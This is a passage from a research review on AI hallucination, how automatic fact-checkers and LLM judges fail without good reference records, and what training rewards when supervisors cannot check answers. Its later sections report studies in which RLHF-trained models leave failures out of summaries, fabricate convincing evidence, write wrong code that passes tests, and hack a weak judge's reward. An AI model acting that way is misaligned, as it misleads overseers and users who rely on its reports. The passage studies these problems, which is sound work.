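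This is consistent with the steep trend for authorship. The average error rate over hundreds of papers can fall smoothly as citations rise, even if individual papers vary a lot. The correlation between a paper's citations and its error rate was only −0.39 for GPT-4o and about −0.47 for the other two models. Word counts also measure how often a subject comes up, while the singleton rate that Kalai and colleagues use depends on how often a particular fact comes up.

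*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model was to the right answer when it was confidently wrong. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, ranking every possible next token at each step. Huang and colleagues took errors in which the model gave its answer at least 95% probability and looked up the rank of the true answer's first token.

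| | Obscure subjects (PopQA) | Better known subjects (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank, Mistral-7B | 42 | 6 |
| Median rank, Qwen-8B | 16 | 5 |

This helps to explain how GPT-4o could recognise authors it couldn't name. A model writing freely will almost never produce an answer ranked 42nd, but it can still choose that answer over three alternatives on a multiple-choice test. The comparison is rough because many names share a first token and the two sets of questions differ in more than popularity. For about a third of Mistral's errors on obscure subjects, the true answer wasn't in the top 100, which looks more like missing knowledge than failed recall.

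Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers, the models repeated the same wrong name for about 68% of these errors. Having the model answer twice, which helped Gemini 3 Pro, would therefore miss most confident errors in small models like these.

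### Where popularity misleads

Medical coding seems to contradict the pattern. SNOMED CT is a catalogue that gives each medical concept a numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the catalogue's US edition. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

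The phrases that most often led to invented codes were routine blood test abbreviations, such as MCV and RDW. But Born and colleagues measured how often phrases appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. A hospital may write "MCV" in every other summary while very few public web pages print its SNOMED code, an arbitrary number that the models may hardly ever have seen. If so, the study is weak evidence against the idea that rare facts lead to fabrication, and good evidence that a subject's popularity is a poor guide to how often a given fact about it appears in training data.

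The correlation also covers only nonexistent codes, not real codes for the wrong concept. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 which phrases to code, it gave the right code 45% of the time, a nonexistent code 14% of the time, and a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and the company's software helped to label the test data. This could bias the accuracy figures, but it shouldn't affect the count of nonexistent codes, which anyone with the catalogue can verify.

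An overseer could easily catch many of the invented codes even without the catalogue, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a checksum calculated from the other digits. When the models had no lookup tool, between 18% and 54% of the distinct codes they produced broke the catalogue's format rules, and in most of the set-ups a wrong checksum accounted for over 99% of the violations. An overseer who checks that digit can have a very low miss rate even though the model's error rate is high.

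Errors that depend on the subject being well known are a more serious challenge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This error draws on a real association, because Obama's name often appears near Chicago. A model that generates the claim that an unknown woman was born in Portland has no such association to draw on.

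To tell these apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model from using the subject's name when it predicted the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as association-based. That is a demanding cut-off, since many correct answers would fall below it too, so the method may undercount these errors. The results for LLaMA-3-8B, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views, were:

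| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, association-based | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, other | 94% | 34% |

Total errors still fall by half, from 95% to 48%, so the basic trend holds. But association-based errors rise from about 1% of all errors to 29%, and they are much harder to detect and prevent. Detectors that read the model's internal state or confidence separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For association-based errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, and the bottom of that range is no better than guessing. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they would get wrong, the models refused 82% of the questions that would have led to other errors and 33% of those that would have led to association-based ones.

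This rough calculation assumes that those refusal rates apply equally to popular and unpopular subjects, and that the model keeps all its correct answers. Wrong answers would then fall from 95% to about 18% of questions on the least popular subjects, and from 48% to about 16% on the most popular, so the gap per question would nearly disappear. But the model would answer few questions about the least popular subjects, and 78% of those answers would be wrong, against 23% for the most popular. A user who sees only the answers would still have good reason to trust the model less on obscure subjects.

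Association-based errors are hard to detect from inside the model, but an overseer with an encyclopedia can catch the Obama mistake in seconds. These errors are dangerous mainly to overseers who rely on the model's confidence rather than on a good reference record.

Models don't always favor famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions models got wrong. If anything, models did better when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist.

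### How much web search helps

Most of these figures come from models answering from memory, but many chatbots can now search the web. Search should reduce fabrication where the web contains the answer.

In an early study, Zhao and colleagues compared four models with and without web access and found that search reduced errors only slightly. One of the four, Sonar-Large, made fewer errors without it. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations on difficult subjects, found that web search in more recent systems markedly reduced failures in the references themselves but did less to ensure that the cited sources supported what the model wrote. For an overseer, a real source that doesn't support the claim may be worse than a made-up one, because a quick check will confirm that the source exists.

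Web search can also fail because it checks the wrong record. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) asked models to recommend agent skills. These add-ons for AI agents came out in December 2025, too recently for many models to have learned about them in training. Even with web search and an explicit instruction to verify each name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 49.4% and GLM-4.5-Air 51.4%. A web search can confirm that a phrase appears online, but the model would need a list of actual skills to confirm that the phrase names one.

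One model in the study had training data that ran to January 2026, after the launch. It had no search tool and recommended nothing for 56.8% of the prompts. Its hallucination rate was 36.7%, lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate with search, although some other systems with search had even lower rates. Abstaining and having newer training data may have helped more than searching, but a comparison between different models can't establish this.

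Born and colleagues' system found the five closest entries in the SNOMED catalogue for each phrase, and the model had to choose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models. It is much less clear that the answers improved. For GPT-5.2, precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell from 72% to 16%, and recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) fell from 45% to 23%, but a separate score for the overlap between its labels and the correct ones rose from 5% to 12%. If the right entry isn't among the five, the model can only choose a wrong one, and because that code is real, it passes any check for existence.

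So search and lookup reduce outright invention more reliably than they reduce error. These results don't show whether search narrows the gap between famous and obscure subjects. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same questions with and without search and sort them by how well the web covers the answer. Authorship is probably an easy case, since even a paper with two citations usually has a page that lists its authors. If no web page records a fact, search can't help the model or an overseer who relies on the web.

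## What automatic graders do when reference answers are missing

An automatic fact-checker usually splits a text into separate claims, looks for evidence about them, and has a judge, typically a language model, compare each claim with the evidence. Suppose a model writes that a soil chemist was born in Leeds in 1951 and won a national medal. The fact-checker splits this into four claims, about her profession, birthplace, birth year and medal. The only page it can find confirms her profession, gives York as her birthplace, and doesn't mention her birth year or a medal. The model's score then depends on how the fact-checker counts the two claims the page doesn't cover.

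| Score | Claims without evidence count as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims that the evidence supports | Errors | 1/4 = 25% |
| Share supported, among claims that the evidence settles | Nothing | 1/2 = 50% |
| Share of all claims that the evidence doesn't refute | Correct | 3/4 = 75% |

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks claims against Wikipedia and labels each one as supported or not supported. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches Google instead. This should leave fewer claims without evidence, but SAFE still labels those claims as not supported. Under both methods, a true but undocumented claim that an obscure person won a medal gets the same label as a wrong birthplace and lowers the model's score just as much.

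VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) has three labels for claims: supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. It leaves out statements that can't be checked, such as opinions. The labels separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't settle, although whoever calculates the score must still decide how to count the unsettled ones.

### LLMpedia's unverifiable claims

Saeed and Razniewski used three labels to check LLMpedia, an encyclopedia they had language models write from memory. They started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each article linked to other subjects, and the model wrote articles on those too, after the system removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". This produced about 1.3 million articles, including a million by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and about 120,000 each by Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The sample depends on the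 model because the models chose the subjects, and the three had only 7.3% of their subjects in common.

A small judge model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article. The system searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article couldn't influence which evidence it found. It checked claims against Wikipedia for the 56.7% of subjects that had a page there, and used a list of 133 vetted websites for the rest.

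For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims, refuted 1.2% and was inconclusive on 30.5%. For subjects outside Wikipedia, it supported 57.6%, counting only subjects for which the vetted sites had usable evidence.

If the unverifiable claims are dropped, the model looks excellent: 68.4/(68.4 + 1.2) is about 98%. But the true share of correct claims is

true share = supported share + unverifiable share × t

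where t is the fraction of unverifiable claims that are true. Nobody knows t. If it is 0, the model is right 68% of the time, and if it is 1, the model is right 99% of the time. At t = 0.5 the figure is 84%. Dropping the unverifiable claims amounts to assuming that t is 98%, the same as for the claims that Wikipedia settles. The model's error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 32%.

There are two reasons to think t is below 98%. Facts on a subject's Wikipedia page probably appear more often in training data than facts the page leaves out, so models should know them better. Some kinds of error are also much easier to refute than others. A page that gives the chemist's real birthplace refutes a false one, but an invented medal is hard to refute because pages rarely list the medals a person didn't win. So even a careful judge will mark many fabrications as unverifiable. But Wikipedia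 leaves out so many true details that t is unlikely to be near 0.

Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam. The comparison is loose because every MMLU answer can be checked against an answer key. Part of the gap therefore reflects information missing from Wikipedia rather than knowledge the model lacks.

The bounds also assume that the judge's labels are right. One person reviewed 99 of its Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and agreed with about 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones. The "refuted" verdicts were less accurate. The reviewer counted only 24 refuted claims in the whole sample, so at least nine of the judge's 33 must have been wrong. Missed refutations could matter more, because refuted claims are so rare. If one in 33 "insufficient" verdicts should have been "refuted",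 the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

An earlier trial on 500 articles, with the same model and settings, gave very different shares: 89.5% supported, 4.5% refuted and 6.0% unverifiable. Perhaps the subjects of those articles were better documented, and the fuller evidence exposed errors that would otherwise have counted as unverifiable. The two samples may also have differed in other ways.

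### Mistaking missing evidence for an answer

A third label is useful only if the judge applies it when it should. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used 293 claims to test a fact-checker built on Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model. For 65 claims about subjects in Wikipedia, the correct label was "not enough information".

The researchers first gave the system small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence. For 39 of the 65 claims, the collection had nothing on the subject, and the system labeled 38 correctly. For the other 26, the collection had passages about a closely related claim, and the system labeled 11 correctly. When the researchers replaced the small collections with a full copy of Wikipedia, the number of correct labels fell from 49 to 14. Nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

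So this judge handled an empty record well but did badly when the record was nearly relevant. If that holds for stronger judges, an overseer should worry most about subjects with a little documentation, where a search returns something plausible that doesn't settle the question. But Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether good evidence supported the new verdicts. Some may have been right, if Wikipedia contained evidence the annotators had overlooked.

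The judges in the internet standards experiment, described earlier, had a similar problem with missing entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's catches fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B's from 13 to 0. Shah and colleagues changed the record's entry from "in force", which was false, to "no replacement recorded", which was true, but this didn't help.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete worked better. It restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, which recovered at most five. But the judges also went back to raising false alarms about some older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing. The warning seems to have made them rely on the texts again and repeat the mistakes they made without a record.

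### Judges that don't know the answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on what it knows. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters using 160 questions that finance professionals wrote and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. In one task, a judge saw two responses to a question, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

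| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, an expert's answer brought agreement back up to 0.83, so most of the drop can't be explained by those questions presumably being harder. The judge did worse on these questions when asked to write its own reference first. If its answer is wrong, it will favour responses that make the same mistake. GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly, so this affected nearly a third of them.

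A good reference can improve grading more than a better judge. With expert references, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them. These judges are all old, and current models could answer many more of the questions, which moves the problem to harder or more obscure ones.

A model can write the reference answers, but they have to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across five judges was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after experts had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

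Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge the news article behind a summary helped it identify real errors, increasing the share of its complaints that were justified. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. When the researchers replaced the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. This is a particular risk on poorly documented subjects, where the closest available document may be about something else.

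Bad complaints do further damage when a system acts on them. In a test of following instructions, Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its work using reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%, but reached 87% when they told the system to revise without a report. Few real judges are that badly informed, but a system answering factual questions also got worse when its judge saw the question and lacked only the source.

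### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may not follow the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they received. If the new reference for a question about a goalkeeper names an unrelated person, the judge should accept an answer that names that person and reject one that names the real goalkeeper. The table gives the accuracy of five judges on science questions. Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

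| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the incorrect reference answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored so far below 50% that it must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference. Prompt changes, such as adding examples or more detailed instructions, helped little.

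Lee and colleagues argue that the problem is a basic limitation of LLM judges that persists in larger models. Their evidence supports this for older judges, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. Overriding the reference also isn't obviously bad. The substituted answers were false, so a judge that ignored them was often grading correctly by the standard most people care about. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges override faulty references and reach the right verdict.

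Overriding the reference does harm when the judge is wrong and the reference is right, for example when a fact has changed since the judge's training. In one test, Lee and colleagues took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the substitute reference. The judges graded about as accurately with the original reference as with their own answer, which suggests that they don't override a reference just because it contradicts their own answer. Their wrong beliefs may be weaker than their right ones.

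Judges also overrode references more often when the substitute was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. So judges will probably tend to accept whatever the reference record contains on obscure subjects. That is useful if the record is right, but it leaves nobody to notice if the record is wrong or out of date.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Expert labels are expensive, so developers would like to use a few of them to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. One way is to have the judge grade a very large set of answers and have experts grade a small random sample from the same source. The difference between the two on the small sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias:

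estimated accuracy = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert score − judge score) on the small sample

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much expert labeling this method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best version of the method helps no more than having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels. No other unbiased method can do better unless it models how scores depend on the individual question.

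Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, then ρ² is at most 1/2. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the judge saves at most half the expert labels.

For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The judge is most useful if it never accepts a wrong answer and all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 40% of answers, half of which are wrong. ρ² is 0.375, and 625 expert labels plus unlimited verdicts are as good as 1,000 expert labels alone. If the judge makes equal numbers of both mistakes, ρ² is about 0.14, and 859 expert labels are needed instead of 625.

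In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for several judges and models on two benchmarks. With yes-or-no scores, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. They also show that even a judge that is right 90% of the time can overstate a model's accuracy by up to ten points.

The theorem doesn't apply if grading is much easier than answering, since the judge can then be right more often than the model. A complete reference record often makes grading that much easier. Without the record, the judge may be no more accurate than the model, and the theorem's limit then applies.

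A more basic problem is that the correction is reliable only if the experts' sample is representative. In the invented example from the start, the overseer passes 95.5% of answers on well documented subjects, where 95% are correct, and 92% on poorly documented ones, where only 60% are correct. If experts can label only the well documented answers, they will estimate a bias of half a percentage point. Subtracting that from 92% gives an estimated accuracy of 91.5% on the poorly documented subjects, which is still more than 30 points too high.

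*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its estimate accounts for how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect outputs, and these rates can differ between groups of outputs. This suits uneven records better than a single correction, but a developer still needs some information about how the judge performs on the poorly documented group.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

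Graders also make many mistakes when the record is complete. For each error on a claim with annotated evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues checked whether the evidence had been lost and, if so, at what point.

| What happened | Small, selected collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The collection had it, but it didn't all reach the judge | 2 | 31 |
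| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had it all, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the small collections, 56 of 62 errors occurred even though the judge had complete evidence. But the researchers designed those collections to make the evidence almost impossible to miss, so most remaining errors had to come from later steps. In the full collections, which are closer to real use, 20 of 90 errors occurred with complete evidence. Some of those 20 may be misclassified, because for real-world claims in the full collections, "complete" meant that the judge had received at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited, which might not have been the passage that mattered.

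In 33 of the 56 errors, the final verdict was "not enough information" although the evidence settled the claim. The judge itself gave that verdict in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but an automatic rule overturned it. One rule, meant to scrutinise claims about what somebody said, blocked a correct verdict on the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. In five cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that a claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict.

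Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, attribute more of the errors to missing evidence. Giving systems evidence selected by annotators, instead of the evidence they had retrieved, raised the accuracy of verdicts by 14 to 22 points. On social media posts about climate change, language models did worse with retrieved evidence than with none, probably because the search returned so much irrelevant material.

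More searching doesn't easily solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches and made about nine model calls per claim, versus about one for the basic system. On 714 new claims about subjects in Wikipedia, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the basic system 55.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results mean that an overseer's miss rate can be substantial even on well documented subjects, so the contrast with poorly documented ones may be smaller than in the invented figures. How much smaller depends on whether the overseer treats "not enough information" as a warning. If it does, it will catch many of the false claims that these fact-checkers failed to refute, but it will also delay some true ones.

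## What training rewards when supervisors cannot check an answer

A fact-checker can answer "not enough information", but training assigns a reward even to an answer that nobody could check. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that training can't produce honest answers to questions such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest reply is the study's conclusion if the study exists, and to abstain if it doesn't. A supervisor who lacks the resources to find out whether it exists has to give the same reply the same reward in both cases.

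### The bounded-supervisor argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The same question has an answer in one possible world and none in another. An honest model answers in the first and abstains in the second.
2. The supervisor has a limited budget for checking each reply. If a check would cost more than the budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the reply.
3. Some plausible reply costs too much to check in either world, so the supervisor sees exactly the same thing in both.
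4. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so the reply earns the same reward in both worlds.
5. The training update depends only on that observation and that reward, so it is also the same.
6. The model therefore can't learn to give the reply in one world and abstain in the other.

The first four steps are hard to dispute if the supervisor never exceeds the budget. Step 5 isn't quite true of real training, because an update depends on the model's input as well as the reward, and a model that has retrieved documents will have different ones in the two worlds. But this difference doesn't help much, since the reward still pushes the model the same way in both.

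Step 6 is the weak step in the argument. Mason and Anand have a computer-checked proof that the updates are identical, but they acknowledge that the step from there to "cannot learn honesty" is informal. Those updates come from one reply to one question, while a model trains on many others and uses the same parameters to answer them all. If training rewards it on checkable questions for answering when its documents contain the answer and abstaining when they don't, it may do the same in the Dr Yamamoto case. The argument therefore shows that uncheckable cases carry no signal about honesty, but not that honesty learned on checkable cases can't carry over to them.

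It does not show that the model will fabricate either, since a model that abstains in both worlds also behaves identically in both. Whether the model fabricates depends on which the supervisor rewards more, an unverifiable answer or "I don't know". Mason and Anand observe that supervisors usually prefer the plausible answer, which has the same effect as the scoring rules that reward guessing.

The argument also fails if the supervisor can occasionally do a full check, even a laborious one. Suppose a supervisor fully checks a random 5% of these replies, gives 1 point for every reply it doesn't catch, and gives 0 for abstaining. Inventing a reply then loses points on average if the penalty for being caught is more than 19 points (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). This works when checking is difficult but possible, but no amount of effort is enough if no record of the subject exists.

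Mason and Anand limit the theorem to checking during deployment, when each check has to be quick and use few resources. They accept that people who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This limit is strange for a theorem about learning, because a deployed model usually isn't learning. The theorem fits best when a developer collects users' quick ratings of live answers and trains on them.

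A companion theorem in the same paper shows that a model that sees only the question can't be honest in both worlds, because it must respond identically in each. But the theorem assumes the same model in both worlds. A model trained in the world where the study exists may have learned about it from its training data, so the theorem matters mainly when the training data is sparse too.

### Confidence and entropy in small models

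Mason and Anand also experimented on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They asked each model 200 questions, half of them answerable. The other half were about things like invented people, fabricated citations and future events.

The models' ratings of their own confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. Guessing scores 0.5, so the models tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better signal. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length.

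This could help an overseer decide what to check. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. If the overseer could check 30% of them, choosing which ones by length raised the acceptable share to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

The confidence result doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that text alone carries no reliable signal. An AUROC of 0.28 is as informative as one of 0.72, because an overseer could distrust the most confident answers, which would work nearly as well as using entropy.

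The entropy signal reversed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a plausible reference is easy to generate. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabricated answers in general have higher or lower entropy. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88 in five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Mason and Anand didn't repeat the confidence test on those models, so the evidence for inverted confidence comes only from small models.

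### A rater who sees only a summary

A supervisor who can't see what happened has to guess, and training can reward an AI for exploiting that guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of this for RLHF. In its model, the AI sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average given that belief. With enough comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

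In this example with invented numbers, an assistant does a job whose second part works half the time, and the rater reads only the assistant's summary. Success is worth 10 points. A failure that the summary mentions is worth −4, and one that it omits is worth −6 because the user will discover it later. Skipping the second part is worth 0.

The job is worth 3 points on average if the assistant reports its failures (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4) and 2 points if it leaves them out (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6). But when the summary doesn't mention the second part, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried it and failed. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, silence seems to be worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 points, which is much better than the −4 for an admitted failure.

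| Behaviour | True value | Rater's estimate if silence suggests a 20% chance of failure | Rater's estimate if it suggests 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports failures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries, and leaves failures out | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Skips the second part | 0 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

The trusting rater trains the assistant to leave failures out, while the suspicious rater trains it to report them. With these numbers, the incentive switches when the rater thinks silence means failure two times out of three.

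Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. To define it, they split the rater's mistakes into two averages. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the same in the other direction. Compared with some reference behaviour, such as the truly best one:

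- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ is higher and the behaviour looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification means that E⁻ is lower and the behaviour is truly worse.

In the example, leaving failures out raises E⁺ from 0 to 2.4, because the rater overestimates the job by 4.8 points in the half of cases where it fails.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because the rater ends up better informed. Suppose the summary now mentions only problems, so silence means either that the second part worked or that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also write a long account of each success, which takes up 2 points' worth of the reader's time. A rater who thinks silence has only a 10% chance of meaning success will value silence at 1 point. On average, the rater then values short summaries at −1.5, although they are worth 3, and long ones at their true value of 2. The assistant therefore learns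 to waste the reader's time with long accounts that prove it did the work.

A more trusting rater makes this worse. If the rater takes silence to mean a 50% chance of success, it gives silence 5 points, so the assistant does best by always skipping the second part. In this example, no belief the rater could hold about silence leads the assistant to both do the job and write short summaries.

The main theorem in the paper is that if training goes wrong in this way, at least one of the two problems must appear. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The proof is short. Write J for a behaviour's true average value and J_obs for the average value that the rater assigns to it. Then

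J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF selects a behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour isn't one RLHF would select. Then the selected behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher or its E⁻ must be lower. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't predict how large the problem will be. It also defines deceptive inflation broadly, by its effect on the rater, whether or not the model represents anything as false. Shi and colleagues chose a similarly broad definition for their taxonomy.

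One solution is for the rater to learn how the assistant behaves. If the rater knows that the assistant always tries and leaves failures out, the rater can count every omission as a failure, and the estimate falls to the true value of 2. Another is to give the learning algorithm information about what raters believe when they see each kind of summary. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases, and it led to the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, developers would have to know what raters believe about things the raters can't see, which is difficult.

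### The best-known experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, using models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

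Training on the reading task used two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate an answer. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people usually wrote a few simple tests.

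They then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. People approved more answers after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose a lot:

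| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People usually cite the rises of 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. Both are rises in the overseer's miss rate, P(missed given error). If the error rate stays the same, the 24.1-point rise increases undetected errors by about 60%.

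Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good, not for being correct. The model in training saw only the start of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to settle the answer in about 88% of cases. Under these conditions, the model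 could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. They found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

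In the original set-up, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. So the missing passages explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the choice of model or the prompts.

The original team replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They argued that real raters often lack time to read a long document, and that a reward model without the passage imitates this. This is reasonable to study, and such a grader has no reference record. But the paper presented the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the missing passages. The effect also disappeared with a newer model that lacked the same information, so the result is fragile even as a test of graders without records.

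Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The programming result is still the best supported. Roughly a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. The remaining evidence is an 18-point rise in one task, with one old 7-billion-parameter model, ten evaluators, and a reward designed to ignore most of the tests.

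### Later experiments with weak judges

Better evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined the reward by judging each solution without a reference answer. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure the results.

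Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. Training with the real answers reached about 77% accuracy. A developer without the answers would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop.

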